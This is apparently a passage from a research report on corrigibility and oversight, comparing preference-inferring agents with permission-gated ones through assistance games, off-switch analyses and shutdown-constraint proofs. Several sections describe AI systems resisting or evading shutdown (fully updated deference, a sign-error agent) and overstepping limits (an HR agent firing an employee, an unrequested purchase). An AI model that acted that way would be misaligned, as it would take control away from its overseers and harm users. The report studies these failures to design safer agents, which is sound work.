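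### What fixed permissions leave out

A standing permission such as "delete promotions older than a month" covers both an expired discount code and a voucher the user has paid for. To protect the voucher, someone would have to foresee it and write an exception. An agent that considers how much each deletion would matter to the user can notice the difference and ask only about the voucher.

It also has a reason to ask questions whose answers it can reuse. Suppose 20 newsletters come from the same sender and Emily wants either all of them or none. With the earlier probabilities, asking about one newsletter gains 4. If the answer settles all 20, asking gains 80 and is worthwhile even if the question is a nuisance. A permission-only agent could get a similar result by requesting a standing permission, but its designers would have to give it a reason to prefer that to 20 separate requests, because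 its rule doesn't provide one.

People also teach by acting, and a robot can miss the lesson if it treats them as if they were working alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. After two blocks, the first shape needs a block at the side next, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape and places a block at the side. A robot that assumes people choose at random among equally good moves reasons that someone building the first shape would certainly do this, while someone building the second would do it half the time. If the robot initially gave the first shape a 25% probability, it now gives it 40%. It still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it puts a block on top and ruins the build, which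 the person could not have prevented by making a different move on that turn.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would have placed a block on top, which leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to reach an optimal solution in a certain class of assistance games. They tested the approach on a simple block-building task of this kind. The person in that task cannot speak, but a mailbox user could tell the assistant which messages to keep.

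An assistant that infers preferences can also give help that nobody thought to request. It might notice that a meeting invitation clashes with a flight booking and hold a later slot. An agent that acts only with explicit permission, and has none to change the calendar, could point out the clash, but the slot might be gone by the time anyone replied.

### From theory to working assistants

For years, researchers tried assistance games only on small problems, such as grid worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied them to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each one incorrectly placed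 or removed.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns from trial and error without planning ahead. Most of the assistant's changes early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding it only for its own blocks, but warned that this was no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from building.

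The AssistanceZero method separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and scoring of each game, but an assistant isn't told what the person will do next or which blocks belong in the house. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both and uses the predictions in its search. It trained with a simulated partner that combined planning with imitation of real players, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

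In simulation, the partner working alone completed 90% of a house and placed or broke 245 blocks. With AssistanceZero helping, the two completed about 93%, the partner placed or broke only 179 blocks, and the assistant built roughly a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to copy an expert human helper saved the partner only about four actions, though it had just nine recorded sessions to learn from.

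Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of these two assistants, and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the copying assistant 1.7, and the human expert 4.0. AssistanceZero dug out foundations after watching someone mark the outline. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

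This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from behaviour and be useful before anyone tells it what to do. But the assistant could only move, place blocks, break them or do nothing, so it had no way to ask a question. Its mistakes were also easy to fix, since the person could remove a wrong block in one action. The study therefore did not test whether such an agent would stop to ask before doing something serious.

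Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a more recent system that applies the theory to existing language models without further training. REVOIR generates several guesses about what the user means and gives each a weight. It then simulates how the user would answer a question under each guess, and estimates how much better it could act afterwards. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking.

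Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to draw on, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions. Language models simply told to reason about the task did not find this balance between asking and inferring. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, they asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

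These users were language models, and even the best version of REVOIR left more than 40% of the preferences unsatisfied. Its questions were also requests for information, not permission. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR often answered first and waited for a correction, because this took less of the user's effort. That is sensible for a trivia question, but an assistant that applied the same calculation to a mailbox would tend to archive first and let Emily object, since archiving is easy to undo.

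Efficient methods are also limited in how well they can do in the worst case. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game repeated over many rounds in which the person's preferences can change. It gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee. Over time, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most theorists doubt. Particular games may be much easier than the worst case. But the guarantee assumes that the assistant learns its reward after every round, and that the person also follows a prescribed learning algorithm, which users of a mail assistant are unlikely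 to do.

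## The case for inferring what is wanted but asking before acting

Even the best version of REVOIR missed more than 40% of its users' preferences. An assistant no more accurate than that could still be useful if it presented its guesses to the user as a draft. A gated agent does this and waits for an answer before acting.

When writing a rule about promotions, Emily may forget the voucher she has paid for, but she will probably recognise it in a list and cross it out. Inference therefore works well for deciding what to propose, which permission rules do badly. But it is a poor basis for authorising the action, so Emily's approval is still needed.

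Requiring an agent to ask before acting matters most when the agent is confident. An agent that only infers preferences will delete even Emily's tax records without asking if it is sure enough, whereas an agent required to ask before permanent deletion will ask however sure it is. Emily will say yes nearly every time, and a defender of pure inference can fairly call the questions a waste of her time. They are useful if the agent's confidence is misplaced, or if Emily wants to make the decision herself.

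### What sets off the gate

A designer can make the gate depend on how much harm an action could do, whether it can be undone, how far it reaches, or how unsure the agent is. Uncertainty is a weak trigger by itself, because a preference-inferring agent already tends to ask when it is unsure, and a confidently mistaken agent would not trigger the gate. Harm and irreversibility depend on the action, so gates based on them can stop a confident agent too. Reach is easy to overlook, because a gate that checks each deletion separately could let an agent delete 5,000 messages on the grounds that deleting any one promotional email is trivial.

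Someone still has to decide which actions are serious. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that a policy should settle this in advance for particular tools, so that the model doesn't have to guess it from the wording of a request. They propose "informed abstention", a pause that blocks the agent's next action, names what is missing and leads to a specific way of continuing. Three kinds of gap trigger it:

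- In a *specification gap*, the operation needs a detail that the user hasn't given. If someone tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus", the agent must ask which Sarah, how much and why.
- In a *verification gap*, the agent can't confirm something it is relying on, such as whether a form it submitted went through. It makes one limited check, then hands the matter to a person if the check fails.
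- In an *authority gap*, the next step would create a binding commitment or a major change that the user hasn't explicitly approved. The agent explains the consequences and asks for approval.

An AI agent needs to ask permission only when it lacks the authority to act. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a failure, catalogued by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which a human resources agent fired an employee after the user had asked only for advice on managing poor performance. More information about the employee would not have given the agent the authority to do that.

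In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, software that enforced these pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability on the authorized scenarios was 75% to 92%, so the software also hindered some work it should have allowed. Designers can adjust this balance, but the models themselves tend to continue without pausing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian trace this tendency partly to benchmarks, many of which give an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number the same score as one that checked.

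### Who answers, and how much the answer covers

The principal is the obvious person to ask, but being asked is not enough to put someone in control. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, lists what an overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. Emily has authority over her own mailbox, but she can't understand the situation if all she sees is "Delete 40 messages?"

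If Emily set a rule earlier, the AI can apply it immediately, at any hour, and it carries her authority because she made it. A signed payment mandate does the same for purchases. But the AI can't tell from the rule that this particular promotion is a voucher.

A second AI model might notice, and it too can answer at any hour, as one does in the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. But its approval is only another estimate. If Emily has appointed the model to approve actions for her, that is the authorization, and the model only judges whether an action falls within it. If the developer added the model without telling her, an action it approves has passed a safety check but still lacks her permission.

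The designer also has to decide how much one approval covers. To delete 500 promotional messages, the assistant could ask about each one, show Emily a single list, or request permission to delete all promotions from now on. Reviewing a whole plan lets Emily see how its steps fit together, but the plan may change after she approves it. If she approves unsubscribing from a newsletter and the link is broken, her approval doesn't cover sending the publisher a complaint instead. Her approval of a list should also cover only the messages on it. Otherwise, the assistant might delete a promotion that arrived while she was reading.

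Approving a class of actions saves the user the most attention but leaves the most to inference, since the agent decides which actions belong in the class. A designer can require different kinds of approval for different actions. In the case of the unwanted ticket to Japan, Shavit and colleagues point out that the company deploying the agent could have stopped it from acting without explicit approval. Requiring approval only for purchases would have been enough, and the agent could still have searched freely for cake supplies.

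### Approval that the agent predicts

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which predicts how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Despite its name, it does not ask the overseer for approval before acting, as a gated agent would. *Abstract approval-direction* defines the score *V*(*a*) of an action *a* as how good the human operator would consider it "upon reflection". A goal-directed agent instead scores outcomes and takes whatever action leads to the best one.

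Suppose Emily's assistant predicts that she would rate showing her a list at 0.9 out of 1, archiving the promotions at 0.75 and deleting them at 0.7. It shows her the list because that option has the highest predicted rating. Christiano expects an overseer to approve of being consulted when the agent might have badly misunderstood something. But after Emily has accepted every list for a year, the assistant may predict 0.95 for deleting and still 0.9 for the list, in which case it deletes the messages without asking.

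Emily hasn't approved that deletion. She may not know that the assistant was considering it, and she never spent the few hours of reflection that would have produced her rating. Any ratings she gives help the agent predict her later ones, so they are evidence of what she would approve, not permission to act. In this report's terms, an approval-directed agent is a preference-inferring agent that estimates the principal's opinion of actions.

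An agent that estimates what its overseer would think of each action still has advantages over one that pursues outcomes. An agent with the goal of an empty inbox might find a drastic way to empty it, while an approval-directed agent would do so only if it expected Emily to rate that action highly. Christiano also expects mistakes to be milder. If an overseer rates actions lazily, the agent does mediocre work, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might work hard against its user and hide the fact. However, the approval-directed agent's decisions are limited by both its own ability and its overseer's judgement, so it won't make a brilliant chess move that its overseer would consider a blunder.

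The ratings also have to reflect the stakes. Christiano imagines an agent that thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the agent drives across. If the overseer instead rates a safe detour 0.995, because it is nearly as good as a safe crossing, the agent takes the detour.

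A designer could turn this into a gated agent by using the predicted ratings to write the draft and requiring Emily's actual approval before any serious action.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that decides when to defer to a human. A layer added to an already trained agent makes this decision. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the layer then chooses to *play* (act on its own) or *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*.

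| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

The human can intervene only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, and to study what would lead an agent to defer voluntarily. A permission-only agent, by contrast, would need permission before it could play at all.

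Their main theorem gives conditions under which an agent that gains by acting more independently can't make the human worse off. One is that the game has a "potential", a single quantity Φ that tracks both players' incentives. Whenever either player changes their own behaviour, the value they expect to get changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Each player's value then splits into two parts:

Agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's behaviour

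Human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's behaviour

Suppose the agent gains 3 by switching from asking to playing in one situation. The human hasn't changed their behaviour, so the agent's second term stays the same and the whole gain comes from Φ. Φ is also part of the human's value, so the human gains 3 from it too. The human's second term might change because the agent is behaving differently, but Overman and Bayati assume that it doesn't fall, which they call the ask-burden assumption. Under that assumption, the human gains at least 3 in total.

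Without that assumption, the human can lose. If Emily likes being consulted and the agent's incentives don't reflect this, her second term might fall by 5 when the agent stops asking. She would end up 2 worse off while the agent gained 3. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the complaint that matters most to defenders of permission, unless the designer builds Emily's wish to be consulted into the incentives both players share.

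The theorem also takes the human's behaviour as given. If Emily always trusts the agent, the same action goes ahead whether or not the agent asks. Acting without asking then can't lead to a worse action than asking, so the guarantee can hold while giving her very little protection.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, so that whatever improves the agent's score also improves the human's. Overman and Bayati subtract from this reward a large penalty for any unsafe action and small ones for asking and overseeing. They also prove that if some pair of strategies avoids unsafe actions altogether, one such pair needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the oversight further alone without risking an unsafe action. A weaker result holds when the rewards aren't identical. If the two players' values never differ by more than *δ*,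 the agent's switching from asking to acting on its own must benefit the human whenever it gains the agent more than 2*δ*.

This depends on what the designer counts as unsafe. Deleting Emily's unwanted promotions harms nobody, so an agent trained on a list of harmful actions would learn to delete them without asking. For it to learn to ask, the list would also have to include deletions she hadn't authorized.

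Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a grid. A program learned an efficient route, and then they placed lava across it in three places. The simulated overseer could recognise immediate danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so when it intervened it picked a safe move at random. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe move and 0.1 for asking. During training, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. The two players, which each intervened about half the time at first, ended up intervening 28.2% of the time, and the program still reached its goal.

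For a more realistic test, they used 144 scenarios in which an assistant has tools and vague instructions, such as a request to place a first trade that doesn't specify an amount or whether to buy or sell. They trained one copy of a language model to play the agent and another to play the human, then tested the pair on 30 scenarios kept out of training. The agent asked 99.4% of the time at risky points and 3.9% of the time at safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of the time at risky points and 2.7% at safe ones.

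This is good evidence that a language model can learn to recognise unfamiliar situations that call for a question, but much weaker evidence about how well approval steps work when a person does the approving. No person took part, and the researchers set up the scenarios so that asking, combined with oversight, always led to a safe next step. A real overseer might read the request carelessly or approve the wrong trade.

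### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, combines inferred intent with explicit decisions in ordinary language. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the October 2026 revision, explains that models taking more consequential actions must understand people's intentions and use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

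The revised Spec also limits what a model may do with that understanding. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI warns equally against a model that follows instructions only literally and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email that they may regret, the model can raise this and help them reflect. It should not treat its prediction of what they would conclude as "a decision the user has already made". This is almost exactly the hybrid view, since the model may use its prediction to decide what to bring up but not to make the decision for the user.

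Other parts of the Spec apply the same idea to actions. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model should check with the user when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection, or when it sees a new opportunity they might want. It should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. The October revision lets users explicitly override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects, so Emily could waive that protection for herself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for leaving such choices to people: if the company trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions for everyone.

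These are aims for training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports. The aims also leave much of the decision about when to check with the user to the model, which has to recognise that a user might regret an email. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would instead use a policy to settle this in advance for high-impact actions.

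Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character and virtue, while the Spec puts more on principles and rules of action, and thinks the gap may have widened. An outsider can check a transcript against a rule about when to ask more easily than against a description of good character, though character may serve better in a case that no rule foresaw. With either approach, a developer who wants a firmer guarantee can put the gate in the surrounding software, where it holds back a deletion whatever the model has concluded about the user's wishes.

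## Whether an agent that learns preferences keeps deferring

A gate in the surrounding software protects Emily only as long as the agent doesn't tamper with it. The off-switch game gives a reason to expect that the agent won't, because an agent that is uncertain about what a person wants gains by waiting for that person's decision. Russell and others hope the same incentive will hold for much more capable machines that could disable their own off switches.

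The result depends on three conditions set out in *The Veto Variable* (2026). The agent must be neither more nor less confident about its objective than its evidence warrants. The person's decisions must be a good enough guide to what they want. And the agent must have no better way of getting the same information.

### When people choose badly

In the simplest version of the game, Emily approves a deletion exactly when it benefits her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who makes mistakes, mostly in decisions that matter little. The probability that this person lets an action go ahead is

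π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*))

where *U* is the action's value to the person and *β*, as before, measures how error-prone they are. When *β* is close to 0 they almost always choose correctly, and when it is very large they might as well toss a coin.

Suppose again that deleting a message is worth either +10 or −10 to Emily, and that *β* is 10. She then approves a good deletion 73% of the time and a bad one 27% of the time. If the assistant thinks the deletion is good with probability 0.6, waiting for her answer is worth

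0.6 × 0.73 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.27 × 10 ≈ 3.3

Deleting immediately is worth 2, less than waiting, so the assistant asks. At a probability of 0.9, waiting is worth about 6.3 and deleting is worth 8, so it deletes without asking. It stops asking once the probability rises above 73%, which is Emily's accuracy. When a good deletion gains as much as a bad one loses, the assistant asks Emily only if she is more likely to be right than it is.

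*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* extends the calculation to any belief the agent might hold and any pattern of human error. Asking helps when the person stops a bad action and hurts when they stop a good one. The agent therefore prefers acting to asking when

P(good) × P(refusal if good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(refusal if bad) × average loss

In the example with a probability of 0.9, the left side is about 2.4 and the right side about 0.7, so the assistant's expected loss from asking is about 1.7.

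A defender of assistance games can reply that an agent should sometimes decline to defer, as a self-driving car should when a child switches on manual driving by accident. The formula also implies that people take more care when more is at stake. If the deletion were worth +100 or −100, Emily would get it wrong less than once in 20,000 decisions, and the assistant would keep asking until it was more than 99.99% sure. But someone who approves requests without reading them is as careless with tax records as with promotions. An agent that relied on the formula would trust that person's approval far too much. An agent that instead overestimated how often a careful person makes mistakes would override someone it should have consulted.

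For an agent whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the incentive to wait:

Δ = *σ*² E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because people's interruptions carry information, and it shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain. The second is what the agent would lose if people interrupted it at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the person is fallible, an agent will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

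Designers can't solve this by making an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied an agent's uncertainty and found that the agent was most useful to the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

An agent might not keep deferring even to a person who never makes mistakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for someone called Alice. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. On average, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. But Neth points out that the assistant might mishear the answer. With these numbers, booking without asking becomes the better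 choice if the assistant confuses yes and no once in every eighty answers.

Neth also questions whether an agent will always want to learn. The proof that information has value assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent following one may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Designers could avoid such theories, but Neth replies that many people are averse to risk and may want their agents to be too. Exact updating also takes so much computation that a realistic agent would have reason to doubt it had updated correctly.

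### What the assistant knows and the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption while keeping the person perfectly rational. In their File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files and an assistant has obtained code to do it. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is written for one version or the other, with all four combinations equally likely. Only the user knows the version, and only the assistant knows the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, which both players share:

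| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Not running it is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 faces +3 or −5, an average of −1, and refuses. A user with version 2.0 faces −1 or +5, an average of 2, and agrees. The two versions are equally likely, so always waiting is worth an average of 0 and 2, which is 1.

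Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits for the user only when it has modern code. Running legacy code yields +3 or −1, depending on the user's version. With modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which yields 0 or +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 7/4. This is the best the user and assistant can do without talking, so an assistant that serves the user's interests will sometimes act without waiting for approval, even though the user never makes a mistake.

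This plan is best because the assistant can't tell the user what it has observed. If it could report the type of code and then wait, the user would approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. The same is true if the person already knows everything the assistant knows. But if the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to ask. In the original game, the person's private knowledge is their own preferences, so an assistant that learns those preferences gets closer to never needing to ask.

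Between these extremes, giving people better information can make an agent defer less. A second version of the game has three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code, A and B. Code A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three systems, and code B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always waiting, for an average value of 1. If the user sees the whole number, the assistant does better by running code A without asking and waiting only with code B, for an average of 4/3. The user can now tell when code B is safe, but only if they know the code is B, which the assistant conveys by waiting only with B.

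Garber and colleagues found the same when communication is limited. They constructed games in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Giving the assistant less information, or the person fewer messages to send, can also reduce deference. The results about information hold even if the person infers nothing from the assistant's choice to wait.

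All these plans maximise the payoff the two players share, but Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. For instance, the user might mind having code run on their computer without being asked. Garber and colleagues also acknowledge that their games last one round and assume that asking questions doesn't reduce the payoff, and that nobody knows how often such cases arise in practice. The obvious remedy for an ordinary assistant is to state the relevant facts in its request, as in "This code is for version 2.0. Shall I run it?"

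### When the model of preferences is wrong

An agent can be uncertain about what a person wants and still be wrong about the range of possibilities. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a game in which a programming error causes this. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is a preference that only the person knows. The preference is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

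In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the agent calculates 2 + 52*θ* instead. It then values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever it learns about *θ* and whatever the person recommends. In half of these cases the person loses 50. That reduces the average by 2.5, more than all the other cases together can add to it. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects a positive reward for continuing and nothing for stopping.

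Carey then made the agent obey the shutdown command automatically, whatever it had concluded. The person can now order the safe action and, if the agent doesn't take it, order a shutdown. This arrangement is worth 1 when the agent works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. The problem returns if the agent can avoid the point at which the command takes effect. A large reward for shutting down would stop the faulty agent from avoiding that point, but a working agent would shut down for the reward too. Carey also tried a shutdown reward equal to what the agent expected to receive by continuing. This worked when avoiding that point slightly reduced the agent's reward, but failed when avoiding it slightly increased the reward.

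Milli and colleagues proposed testing an agent's model before trusting it. The agent would obey orders for a trial period, then act on inferred preferences only if its model had predicted those orders well. Carey showed that an agent with a serious flaw could pass this test. Suppose an assistant's software records archiving and deleting as the same action, "remove from inbox". Emily archives messages throughout a month-long trial and the assistant predicts every removal correctly, but when the trial ends it starts deleting messages itself.

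An advocate of assistance games could give the agent a wider range of hypotheses, including the possibility that its reward formula contains a sign error. An order to shut down would then be evidence of the error. Carey replies that no practical system can reason about every possible world and every possible set of values, so it would have to use shortcuts, and programmers could make mistakes in those too. Carey prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even when much of the rest of the system is faulty. The agent would also need a reason to keep the module and no reason to remove it. Carey considers such a design feasible but does not produce one.

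### When there is nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their model is limited because the agent's only source of information is the person's decision about the switch. With other sources, an agent might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has developed this into an objection called the "problem of fully updated deference".

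Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong but can't tell which of the other two theories is right.

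Suppose that making the right product is worth 1 and making the wrong one is worth 0. The AI can expect 0.5 whether it guesses or makes half of each. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want, perhaps less efficiently, for a result worth 0.7. Shutting down is therefore better than either of the first two options, but the AI could get close to 1 by staying on, finding out which theory is right, and then making the right product.

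The AI has reason to shut down only if it believes that people's behaviour reflects what they want. *Updated deference* argues that the same belief implies the AI can learn what they want by watching them, and that deferring has no further value once it has learned all it can. An AI that expects to reach that point may resist being switched off now so that it can act on its conclusions later.

The essay considers several ways around this. Designers could make the AI believe that it can't learn anything more from people, but then it would have no reason to think their decision to switch it off was informed. They could instead make it believe that people's actions are acceptable under every remaining theory but don't show which theory is right. But a capable AI could probably then find an action that did better under all of them. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the AI will average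 over it and act as if it had a fixed goal.

The dispute is about an AI that learns the wrong goal, since people would have little reason to stop one that learned the right goal. Astral Codex Ten reports three replies from Russell, along with Yudkowsky's answers. One reply addressed a further objection, that nobody knows how to make modern AI systems play assistance games at all. Russell said this was true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but said nobody knows how to direct such a system at things in the outside world rather than just at its sensor readings.

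Russell also argued that a method for learning preferences is real progress, just as writing a correct program for finding square roots achieves more than guessing the root of one enormous number. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning human values may be much simpler than the values themselves. But he replied that if the rule leads the AI to the wrong values, having learned them doesn't make the AI any easier to switch off.

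Finally, Russell argued that the AI would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. It would begin with weak assumptions about what people want and narrow them as evidence came in. This answer works if those assumptions include people's actual preferences as a possibility, because the AI should then become confident only as it becomes right. If they exclude those preferences, more evidence makes the AI confident in something false, as happened with the sign error. Uncertainty about preferences therefore lets people correct mistakes that the AI already considers possible, but it doesn't reliably let them correct a mistake in how the AI interprets their corrections.

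Yudkowsky's argument concerns an AI that can prevent its own shutdown, which a mail assistant probably can't do. A milder version applies to ordinary assistants, which can stop asking without disabling anything and before they have learned everything. In the earlier example, the assistant stopped consulting Emily at 73%.

### Making deference a constraint

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they have to give something up to do so. Designers who want reliable deference may therefore have to require it separately.

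Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, propose letting an agent pursue its task only in ways that satisfy three constraints:

- *Obedience* means that the agent shuts down whenever the person tells it to.
- *Vigilance* means that the person does tell it to whenever, given what they know, letting it continue would be worse than stopping it.
- *Caution* means that shutting it down never leaves the person worse off, on average, than some acceptable baseline.

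Without the caution constraint, an agent could satisfy the other two constraints and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If Emily's assistant is moving her mail to a new account, it shouldn't delete the originals until the copies are safe, or she couldn't stop it halfway without losing mail. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent satisfying all three constraints does the person no net harm on average.

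Carey and Everitt compare an obedient agent with one that shuts down whenever it should, which may work out the right moment without being told. The second agent can be just as beneficial, but it might ignore a person's instructions and do what it infers they want. It would keep ignoring them even if the person came to care more about being obeyed. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent leaves people free to change their minds in this way only if it is obedient and keeps them vigilant, assuming that the change doesn't itself make them less vigilant.

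Vigilance and caution are hard to specify because both depend on what is good for the person. A designer who could specify that exactly would have little need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans and penalising large or irreversible effects. They doubt that existing methods will always be enough, because the constraint requires people to be vigilant with probability 1.

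Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids some of this by scoring deference directly. The agent has five goals, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. It adds up its scores on all five after multiplying each by a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that lower goals can't outweigh higher ones. The first condition on them is

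*α*₁ > *α*₃ + ½*α*₄ + *Bα*₅

where *α*₁ to *α*₅ are the weights in order of priority and *B* is the most the task can be worth, for good or ill. The score for waiting is +1 and the score for acting without approval is −1. If the mailbox task is worth between −10 and +10 and has a weight of 1, then weights of 43 for waiting, 22 for truthfulness and 21 for avoiding irreversible effects satisfy this condition. Acting without approval costs the assistant 2 × 43, or 86. The most it could gain on the other goals by doing so is 44 + 21 + 20, or 85.

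Such an agent waits even when it is certain what Emily wants and thinks she answers carelessly, so neither noisy choices nor private information changes its behaviour. In the File Deletion Game it would always wait, and since Nayebi's version lets the agent send messages, it could also report the type of code and earn the full 2. It is in effect a gated agent that needs approval for every action.

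The proof assumes that the agent can measure its five scores accurately. If it has to learn them, the chance of a violation in a single decision grows in proportion to the errors in the learned scores. Nayebi also gives a guarantee for work that takes many steps, but it requires the gaps between weights to exceed an amount that grows with the importance of later steps. This is possible only if each step counts for less than a ninth as much as the one before, and few useful assistants could give later steps so little weight.

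Nobody can fully check such a design from outside, either. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever break the rules. A program can, however, efficiently check whether an agent will break them within a limited number of steps.

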